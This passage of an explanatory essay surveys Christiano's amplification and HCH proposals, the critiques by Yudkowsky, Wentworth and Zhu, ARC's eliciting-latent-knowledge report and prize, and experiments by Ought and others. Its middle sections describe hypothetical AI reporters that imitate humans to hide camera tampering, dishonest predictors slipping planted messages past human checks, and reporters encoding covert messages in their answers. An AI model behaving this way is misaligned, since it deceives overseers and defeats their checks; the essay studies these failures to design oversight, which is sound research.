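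Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thinks people eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each has little time. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a second network to start from the first one's final state won't raise that limit, because there is no outside feedback about which moves win. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about how such a limit would work, but disagree about how high it is for people with notebooks.

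### How much the notes can carry

In the discussion that followed *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a reader argued that some problems, such as how to upload a human mind to a computer, need at least a year of a competent scientist's thinking. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, really couldn't match one scientist with a year. The reader conceded that they plausibly could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would work about 1.7 million hours in total.

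Short consultations do not add up because each person needs time to catch up on earlier work. If each person has *T* hours and needs *R* hours to absorb what the others have found, *T* − *R* hours remain for new work. With a week each, people might spend a day or two reading and still make progress. With ten minutes each, *R* soon exceeds *T*, and adding more people achieves nothing. The notebook on calculus would eventually grow so long that each new stranger would spend the whole day reading it.

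Christiano answers that nobody has to absorb the whole notebook. Two people can each be responsible for a different part of a theory, and a third can use the theory by consulting them. To find the slope of *x*² + *x*³, for example, one stranger needs only the rule that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. Others can supply the slopes of *x*² and *x*³, which are 2*x* and 3*x*². He claims that if people can formalise something, they can spread it across a group in this way. In his view, a mathematician's intuition is mostly a faster way to reach what the formal rules would also reach.

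Another reader pointed out that the parts of a hard problem often inform each other, so a scientist might spend the whole week catching up and then vanish. Christiano replied that a person who needs results from another branch can ask for that whole branch to be worked through again as a sub-question. Running the full tree this way would be extremely wasteful, but he doesn't intend for anyone to do that.

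In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader asked what ten levels of people could do with a day and ten questions each. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass pointers to one another, though he added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The reader replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level. The exchange ended there, without the description that sceptics are missing.

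Christiano's answer works well for people who use calculus but less well for people who have to invent it, because there are no formal rules to distribute until somebody has found them.

### Knowing what to ask

Suppose a stranger wants to know how steep the curve *y* = *x*² is at the point where *x* is 3, and has never heard of a derivative. These questions would settle it:

- How steep is the straight line from *x* = 3 to *x* = 3.1? (6.1)
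- How steep is the line from 3 to 3.01? (6.01)
- How steep is the line from 3 to 3.001? (6.001)

Each question takes only arithmetic, and the answers approach 6. But the stranger might just as easily ask for *y* at that point, or for *y* divided by *x*, and get 9 and 3, which are correct but don't help. Somebody who thinks of asking about shorter and shorter lines already has the main idea of differential calculus.

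John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the general argument in 2022. He accepts that some work divides well, such as work on production lines and in competitive markets. But he objects that a scheme for aligning AI has to divide nearly every problem it meets, including the sub-problems each division produces, and a single one that people can't divide could ruin the whole attempt. It is easy to list sub-goals that together cover a problem, but a good division also has to keep each piece fairly independent of the others, and he thinks such divisions are rare and hard to find.

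Wentworth's evidence is mostly from ordinary business. A lawyer knows contract law and a business owner knows what the contract is for, but Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, yet he sees no general solution. An engineer who commented on the argument described the same problem within a team, where sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, but nobody will notice this unless one person understands both.

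Firms are an imperfect model for HCH because employees have different interests, whereas copies of one person share theirs. A firm also has to teach its procedures to every employee, while developers could work out a procedure once and build it into every copy of a model. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and wanted somebody to test it on people. He found the point about shared interests less convincing, because he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people whose staff mostly wanted the same thing. His objection seems right for the calculus notebook, where nobody knows which question to write down even though no stranger is trying to mislead another.

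Christiano's discussion with his critics contains a partial reply. People can share the work of considering several approaches to a problem and checking how well each fits the facts. Where a scientist would rely on insight, the tree could collect many proposals from copies of H and examine them all. Thousands of strangers could suggest ways to measure steepness, and others could test the suggestions on straight lines, where everyone knows the answer. But a search that wide may also find a proposal that fools the people testing it, so the scheme depends on whether short consultations are enough to evaluate a proposal securely. Christiano hopes they are, partly because the group that evaluates a proposal can be much larger than the search that produced it.

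The tree also has a narrower job than a firm or a research field, because it only has to judge what a particular model proposes and find out what that model knows. If the predictor already uses calculus, the strangers needn't invent it. They can watch the predictor turn curves into slopes and try to work out what it is doing, which helps a lot if its methods are open to study. Wentworth's objection then applies to studying the predictor, since people would also have to divide that work well.

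### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan seems to have had knowledge that nobody could write down. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu recounts a puzzle that a friend gave Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is from 50 to 500. The house numbers on one side of house *x* add up to the same total as those on the other side. The puzzle is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When asked how he did it, he said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He had then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

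Zhu thinks explicit reasoning can check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 claims, but he doubts it could have produced them. If HCH is universal, it should know everything that an AI theorem-prover reasoning as Ramanujan did would know. Zhu sees no reason to expect that from people who break their reasoning into words.

The puzzle does have a written route, though. The two totals are equal when

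*x*(*x* − 1)/2 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2

which simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, *p*² − 2*q*² = 1, and the standard way to solve it uses the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...)))

Cutting the fraction off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one solves the equation. With *p* = 577 and *q* = 408, the street has 288 houses and *x* is 204.

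A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute, and that the rest would be immediate to someone who had spent as long on continued fractions as Ramanujan had. It also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before going to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step, and that his results didn't simply come to him.

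This makes Ramanujan a weaker example than he looks, but the general problem remains. A skill learned over many years may exist only in the connections of a person's brain and work only when that person considers the whole problem at once. Christiano admits that a tree of brief consultations can't reach such a skill and would have to rebuild the ability from scratch through slower, explicit reasoning. He therefore thinks the important question is whether a person who had never acquired the skill could, with enough helpers, still do everything it does. For the house puzzle they could, because someone who never thinks of a continued fraction can still find the answer, though slowly, by testing all 451 possible values of *n*.

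Another reader questioned whether Christiano's hoped-for budget of *kn*, with *k* a constant, would be enough for the tree to make sense of an opaque program that runs for *n* steps. Taking the program apart and developing whatever new theory explains why it works might take far more than a constant multiple of the program's running time. If *k* is 10 and the work takes *n*² steps, understanding a program that runs for 1,000 steps would take 100 times the tree's budget, and for a million steps it would take 100,000 times.

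I think this is the most serious objection about capability, and it doesn't depend on Ramanujan. A tree that could eventually understand the predictor would still be useless if it always did so too late. One reader suggested that the tree could mark as suspect anything it fails to understand within its budget. That would be safer, but it would also discard the good plans that Christiano wants to keep.

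In 2018, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people would convincingly demonstrate within a year or two that they could divide tasks like Yudkowsky's without following rules blindly. Two years later, he said progress on somewhat easier questions was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. The experiments with teams of short-term workers are the best evidence on whether he was right to be hopeful.

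### Good people in a bad system

Suppose the strangers' notebook ends with a new way to train neural networks. The person who divided 0.2 by 0.1 on day 900 was honest and kind but didn't know what the number was for, so their kindness can't affect whether somebody uses the method to train a helpful model or a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky compares this with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions written in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because nothing in it does. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But if the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food makes no difference to the order. Yudkowsky argues that people can likewise apply their values only to what they understand. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because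 they couldn't tell which departures would do good.

Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argues that a system goes wrong when some process in it selects for results that people don't want. He aims to start with weak assistants that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. His induction relies on this plan for the step from trustworthy assistants to a trustworthy team, but he has not shown that the step always holds.

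A commenter objected that the pressure to misbehave is always there, as it is whenever one person hires another. Christiano answered that human employees bring interests of their own, from their evolution and from everything they have thought since. But he listed several pressures that could arise in a tree, which he was still struggling with. The people in it might deliberately use powerful methods to stay competitive and be unable to control those methods. Reasoning that pursues its own goal might arise somewhere inside the tree. Ideas might also spread because people like passing them on.

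The last of these can happen without bad intentions. Suppose two notes about calculus are in circulation. One says that the slope of a product is the product of the slopes. The other says to multiply each factor's slope by the other factor and add the results. The first is wrong but easier to remember and explain. For *x* times *x*, it gives a slope of 1 everywhere, while the correct rule gives 2*x*. A quick test at *x* = 3 exposes the mistake. Where no such test exists, the simpler note may reach the top of the tree instead of the correct one. Wentworth worries particularly about urgent messages, in which someone far down the tree ignores their question and insists that the person at the root must hear something else. In a very large tree, a few of these would be persuasive enough to reach the root.

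Goals can also get lost as they pass from one group to another. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which an operator wants YouTube to earn more, one group of assistants decides that more views would help, and another group raises the number of views by counting each one three times. Each group did as it was asked. Zhu lists two remedies that Christiano was pursuing. Reliability amplification combines agents that are usually right into a group that is almost always right. If each of three agents is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But assistants with the same training will often make the same mistake, and then voting helps much less. Security amplification reduces the number of questions or arguments that make the group behave wildly. Zhu says it is still an open question in Christiano's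 programme how to make assistants more capable without losing their good behaviour.

### Copies that are not exact

The practical scheme replaces most of the people with trained models, so its developers also have to trust those models. Suppose they train a model to write the notes that one of the strangers would have written. They can check whether the notes contain the right mathematics, but it is much harder to check that the notes contain nothing else.

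Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. In his example, an AI has to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run the program and see that it solves the cube, but the program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, and no score for solving cubes would reveal that. An exact copy of a trustworthy person avoids the problem, because its output has only the properties that the person's own would have. Yudkowsky thinks this is the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach.

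He doesn't think anyone can rely on exact copies, because copying somebody perfectly is usually harder than beating them. Building a Go program that a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shusaku, the nineteenth-century master, would be harder than building one that could beat him. People are far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A model that could imitate people perfectly would therefore probably already be superhuman, and developers would need some other way to make it safe, so the whole scheme may be circular.

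The danger of an imperfect copy depends on what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of a stranger that was known to differ from the original only in being slightly slower at algebra. But knowing only that human judges can't tell the copy from the original gives no protection against anything those judges would miss.

Small differences also take a great deal of data to detect. Christiano had once suggested training perhaps a million varied predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and comparing them with real people wherever they disagreed. In Yudkowsky's MIRI essay, a tree sends a quadrillion messages, and a billion of them are places where a planted message would do harm. A dishonest predictor gives each planted message a chance of one in a million, so about a thousand get through. Meanwhile, it gives the honest messages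 almost the same probability as an honest predictor does. After *N* checks against real people, the odds in its favour have fallen only by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*N*/1,000,000)

Seven million checks, each taking a person a day, would make the odds about 1,100 to 1 against a dishonest predictor passing them all by luck. Yudkowsky doubles the number of checks to 14 million, because some dishonest predictors in a pool of a million will get lucky. Christiano guessed that a clever method would need only a few checks per bad predictor. He had in any case become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

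Christiano also agrees that perfect imitation is implausible, but says his approach never depended on it. The copies may be clumsy and make many mistakes, as long as none of them is working towards something harmful. He relies on informed oversight and on searching for situations that bring out bad behaviour to make sure of that. He says that if Yudkowsky could show either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

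This works only if the overseer is more capable than the model, so the argument about trust depends on the argument about capability. A tree of strangers that understands calculus might notice that a model's note on slopes contains a step with no mathematical purpose, but one that can only follow the steps would copy the note and pass it on.

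## The case that training finds things assisted humans cannot

The scheme might fail even if every objection so far is mistaken. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and helpful, but argue that the predictor could still know things the assisted humans don't, because training may produce some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to amplification and debate, and by then he thought the most severe were those that remain even with honest and helpful assistants.

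The argument takes the form of a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which the training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal. The failures the breaker describes have to be unambiguous, such as a reporter that says the diamond is in the vault although the predictor knows it is gone. A thief who swaps the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be too borderline.

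### When the operator labels the tampering

The builder proposed letting a human operator tamper with the vault and label the result. This failed because a reporter could imitate a very thorough observer. In practice, no observer can check every trick, but the reporter can still get a perfect score by searching as well as the predictor does.

Suppose the operator exploits a flaw in the camera's software. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond, it must have identified that flaw. A reporter that searches equally hard among human explanations will find the flaw too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also gets the answer wrong. The training set therefore contains no example on which the direct translator does better than this reporter.

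The two reporters give different answers only when a stronger AI runs the vault and exploits something no human knows. In the report's example, the AI uses an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory with a sequence of operations that looks harmless.

### Gradient descent against science

The builder's next idea is to teach people the missing fact. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, including reading, arguing and running experiments. AI assistants could do this faster and on a larger scale. An operator who learned about the transistors from these assistants could label such attacks correctly.

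The breaker replies that the predictor learned by gradient descent, not by doing science. Gradient descent makes small changes to a network, none of which has to correspond to an idea, whereas science proceeds by changes that somebody understands. There is no obvious reason why the two processes should find the same things with the same amount of computation. Science may need less computation to find some kinds of knowledge, and gradient descent may need less to find others.

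The report's example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. To train such a system, developers mainly need many sequences with known shapes. A model that had to predict the shape and also explain why the protein folds that way, in pieces that people can check, would need a correct account of how the shape comes about, and nobody has a large stock of such accounts to train it on. Christiano and colleagues think it very plausible that this model would cost significantly more to train than a more powerful future AlphaFold. They can imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

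This counterexample works even if humans could understand every fact the predictor knows. Say the predictor took 100 units of computation to train, and the developers can use 10 more to make it safe. The labels will be right if the assistants need only 10 units to discover what the predictor knows about transistors, but if they need 1,000, the computation will run out with 1% of the work done. A reporter that imitates these partly informed people will then seem perfect to everyone who checks it, and will miss any attack that depends on what the assistants didn't discover.

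### Letting people borrow the best model

If gradient descent is so good at finding models of the world, people could use it to choose what they should believe, an approach called imitative generalisation. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrates it with dog photographs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). People who don't know dog breeds have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and they need to label new photographs in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a lot of white at the bottom of the picture means "husky". A person would find that rule absurd, and imitative generalisation makes use of this judgment.

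The method searches for the *z* that maximises

log P_H(*z*) + Σᵢ log P_H(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

Here *z* is a set of instructions for recognising breeds, *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th labelled photograph and *y*ᵢ is its label. P_H(*z*) is the probability a human, H, assigns to the instructions before seeing the labels. P_H(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*) is the probability H assigns to the correct label for photograph *i*, assuming the instructions are true. Σᵢ sums the second term over all the photographs. *Summary for the Alignment Newsletter* points out that this is Bayes' rule in logarithms, leaving out a constant that is the same for every *z*. H can judge the instructions and each photograph separately, so nobody has to study the whole collection at once.

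In the table below, H thinks the sensible instructions are a thousand times more probable than the rule about white pixels. The scores use natural logarithms, and the highest score wins.

| Instructions *z* | P_H(*z*) | Probability given to each correct label | Score on 100 photographs | Score on 200 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like | 1/100 | 0.90 | −15.1 | −25.7 |
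| Huskies have white pixels below them | 1/100,000 | 0.90 | −22.0 | −32.6 |
| The white-pixel rule, if it fitted better | 1/100,000 | 0.95 | −16.6 | −21.8 |

When both rules fit the photographs equally well, H uses prior judgment to choose the sensible one. People then follow the chosen instructions to label the new photographs, and developers train a model on those labels. People do all the generalising from snow to grass, so the model only has to reproduce their labels on photographs like those it trained on.

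In the last row, the silly rule fits slightly better and overtakes the sensible one after 128 photographs, because the prior counts only once while each photograph adds evidence.

Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard because gradient descent can't be applied to them directly, and much of what people recognise by eye is difficult to put into words. Instructions about protein folding would be even harder to write, since people can't rely on sight. She also considers making *z* a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. But labelling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the old photographs just as well, so H would have to notice that the supposed husky detector ignores ears, tails and fur. Nobody knows which notes would be enough for a network that predicts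 something less familiar than dogs.

### A world-model without diamonds

Christiano and colleagues again assume that this works. In the SmartVault, *x*ᵢ is the start of a video together with the vault's actions, *y*ᵢ is what the camera showed next, and *z* is a picture of the world that people adopt with the help of assistants. If the search finds a *z* as good as the predictor's own model, people can use it to operate the vault and label what happened. The builder hopes that *z* will add facts about transistors without changing the idea of a diamond.

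The breaker answers that the best *z* may not include the concept of a diamond. Its score depends mainly on how well it predicts camera pictures, and over millions of videos a small advantage in prediction can outweigh H's preference for familiar concepts, as it did with the white pixels. People who adopt such a model could predict the next picture very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the vault. The outcome would be as bad or worse if the word "diamond" stayed in the model but came to refer to something else without anyone noticing.

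The usual illustration of an ontology mismatch is a human who thinks about solid objects and an AI that thinks about atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful mental image but don't consider it very likely. If it did occur, people might also discover the new theory through science more easily than training would, and the translation might be fairly easy to pick out. Another possibility is an AI that makes long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that never mention what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models too messy for anyone to describe as more or less detailed than the human picture. They point out that large language models already contain some structures that people recognise and many that they don't.

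At this point, they say, people and their assistants face the original problem again. They have a model that predicts very well, but they still need to match its parts to concepts such as "diamond". In 2019, Christiano hoped that finding this match would be no harder than finding the model. The 2021 report keeps some of that hope, but it asks for a detailed account of how people would recognise the right match, and nobody has supplied one.

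### How much the argument assumes

The objection to amplification is largely about how much computation it needs. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a post from August 2022, says its author had expected the report to question whether these methods were robust, but found only the objection that they might need too much computation. The author thought this was a strange worry in the SmartVault example, because someone with a diamond worth guarding so elaborately could presumably pay for more computation.

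According to the report, if the safe version costs much more than the unsafe one, some other developer will have a strong incentive to use the unsafe one. This assumes competition, so the argument would weaken if developers agreed to pay for safety or a government made them. A safeguard that multiplied costs by ten might then be acceptable. But the report gives no upper limit for the gap between training and science, so even a larger budget might not be enough.

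The focus on the worst case also sets a high standard. Christiano and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and no time to invent another. They also find simple imaginary cases quicker to work with than experiments. Their practical advice is less strict. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters, distrust any plan for which even one reported tampering, and push amplification and debate as far as they could. They think this might catch many bad reporters, so amplification may still be worth doing despite the counterexamples.

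The builder's best reply is to deny the gap. Perhaps organised groups of people can learn anything that gradient descent can, with about the same resources. Whatever a network learns about transistors improves its predictions because transistors behave in some regular way, and people can look for the same regularity. Their assistants are also trained networks, and could develop alongside the predictor instead of starting science from scratch. Christiano and colleagues accept in a footnote that a good argument along these lines would defeat their counterexample. They say only that the gap looks plausible on the surface, and that they can't see how the builder would rule it out when the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a fact in a particular way.

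The breaker needs only one plausible exception to defeat the builder's proposal, which has to cover every kind of knowledge. This is a reasonable way to look for a guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often a real tree would fall behind a real predictor. The AlphaFold comparison is an intuition about the compute required, with no measurements behind it. The objection shows that the case for the tree is incomplete, but showing that the tree loses would take evidence about how much compute training actually requires.

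### Penalising the wrong kind of reporter

Each improvement in the data left some version of the human simulator with a perfect score. At first it imitated an ordinary observer, and by the end it was imitating the best-informed people the budget could produce. So Christiano and colleagues looked for a way to tell the reporters apart by how they compute their answers. Training would then minimise

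error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity can favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter, over the direct translator when the predictor is large. The penalty seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary can get longer as the predictor grows, and the human model stays the same size. The report's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The imagined people of this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they recognise objects by how they behave, for instance by drifting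 diagonally. The direct translator has to store the full pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator stores only the objects' behaviour. If the objects are large enough, the patterns take up more room, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

A penalty on computation has a better chance. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video, whereas the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The breaker's counterexample requires a predictor so large, perhaps with 10¹³ variables, that looking up the relevant ones takes longer than imitating a person. It also requires training questions that are fairly easy for a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of harder questions would make direct translation take less computation than imitation.

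They also tried penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so an honest reporter should be able to answer earlier. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as the diamond is certain to either be safe or look safe can answer "yes" before the honest one can answer.

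Another approach compares answers across many plans. Suppose that the vault stops the robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera another 1%, and that the diamond looks safe in both cases. Some plans keep accessing one location in memory. People can see this but don't know why it matters. The predictor has learned that this access helps corrupt the camera, and it gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering. The diamond then looks safe about 50% of the time, although people would have expected 2%. The human simulator splits the 50% evenly between the two explanations people have, reporting tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time. It hardly ever reports both at once, although unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and the two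 coincide about as often as unrelated events should.

A check for this pattern would count against the human simulator, unless training produced a reporter that adjusted its stories to pass the check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter exists and could take little compute to run, but they say their argument is far from conclusive. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that some method works in the worst case.

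### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. Most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples new to it.

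The largest group of prize-winners wanted the reporter to be useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. An honest reporter passes on facts about what is behind the camera picture, so its answers should help more than those of a human simulator. But a dishonest reporter can use its answers as a code, by varying its wording or making up answers to questions that nobody can check. Entrants dealt with the simple versions of this problem by allowing only short, consistent answers. ARC replied that many complete stories may fit the same video, some with tampering and some without, and that the reporter could send a message by choosing among them, whatever had really happened.

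Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, each time putting a false picture in front of the camera. This takes a second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. By the tenth attempt, the picture goes up in about a five-hundredth of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". But training can measure changes only in the predictor's internal state, which may not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but reverses the sentence's meaning.

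Other prize-winners compressed the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions about the world but no longer revealed what the camera showed. The best compression might be a code for what people would believe, though the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a code in practice. The entries made things harder for the breaker, who had to assume more about the predictor and the reporter. That is some progress, and a safeguard that fails only in stranger circumstances is useful in practice, but it doesn't provide the worst-case guarantee that ARC wanted.

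### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved further from the tree in its 2025 and 2026 work. ARC still looks for explanations of what happens inside a network, but people no longer have to understand them. *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation in a formal language that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves. If this works, assisted humans won't need to keep up with gradient descent, at least for this task.

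Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's wider plan. Developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. They would need a precisely defined way to score outcomes, which could be too slow to use in practice. They could also use a tool to check whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons. In the SmartVault, the right reason for a picture of a diamond is that the diamond is there.

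If catastrophes are rare enough, running the model and counting them won't give a useful estimate of their probability. For example, a million trials of flipping 30 fair coins would almost certainly never produce all heads, but anyone who knows how coins work can calculate the chance as 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion. *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's matching sampling principle, a conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the underlying structure should be able to estimate at least as well.

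The Alignment Research Center has developed some fairly general methods that compete with sampling, and has started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for simple networks with random parameters. One of its researchers wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022, according to the center's *Michael Winer* page. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director calls the research an ambitious bet and plans to spend six months finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. The contest's networks are untrained, so success with them would not show whether the method can extract what a trained predictor knows about a missing diamond.

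## Can recursive consultation answer hard scientific questions?

Several groups have tried dividing real work among people or models who each see only part of it. The results depend heavily on whether anyone knows how to divide the task before starting. Schools teach people how to split up a long multiplication, but the strangers with the calculus notebook had to discover which questions to ask. An experiment with tasks like multiplication can show that a tree can carry out a plan. To find out what an unfamiliar predictor knows, the people in the tree would also have to come up with the plan.

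### Puzzles with a known recipe

In the amplification experiment of 2018, a hand-written program did all the dividing. One puzzle gave the model a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges 64 items, and asked where item *x* ends up after *k* applications of the rule. The program relied on two identities:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)))

To follow an item for 13 steps, the program first finds where the item is after 6 steps, then where it is after another 6, and then looks up the last step. It splits each question about 6 steps into two questions about 3, and splits those into single steps.

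Christiano and colleagues used 6,000 to 24,000 calls to such programs per puzzle. Each assisted answer depended on several answers from the level below, so mistakes carried upwards and the assisted answers were slightly less accurate than the ones they relied on.

They expect the method to extend to messier work because splitting a question among agents needn't be efficient. If ten agents together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from. They sketch how a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk. But nobody carried out that comparison, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn from a good procedure for splitting questions.

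### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, a group working with Ought ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers had to work out for themselves how to divide up each problem. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of exercises that need both some mathematical insight and a working program. A simple example is counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then passed them to someone who had not seen any of the work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

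The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or about 288 ten-minute turns, an average of seven per problem. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes each, and some of them might have needed only a few more turns. But the longest chain, with 41 people, failed after nearly seven hours, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody managed to find in ten minutes.

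One player later described opening ten pages of notes and spending the entire turn reading them, the problem sceptics had predicted for short consultations. The same player did best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Whoever wrote the test didn't need to understand the rest of the problem, but somebody before them had to realise that it would help.

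This direct evidence about people isn't encouraging, but it is weak, because the players had little practice and the organisers never carefully compared the relay with people working alone. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient. A tree might also suit these problems better than a linear relay, since its members can hand out separate pieces and don't all have to read the same notes.

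### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested an easier task, in which someone else had already divided the problem into steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they could call true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert supported this claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step in its argument.

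The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting everything would have been right 51% of the time. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and two other rules they tried scored 59% and 55%. One layer of argument scored 65%, and they couldn't show that two layers were better.

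The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, but he or she meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, which mentioned, for instance, that one of the characters had graduated from college. The second expert knew this but could answer only with short quotations, and the evidence was scattered across the page.

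Ought thought that written explanations, better training for judges and deeper trees would all help. They might, but the judges struggled with a one-page film review that an expert had divided for them. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people could divide a scientific question, because no participant had to do so.

### Summaries of whole books

The largest of the early experiments, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels, with people and the model working on the same tree of tasks. A simple program cut each book into passages, the model summarised the passages, and then it summarised the summaries until one remained. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two attempts by the model. At the higher levels they used the model's summaries from the level below, so they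 could judge a summary of a book they had never read. Having people read whole books would have made each example over 50 times as expensive.

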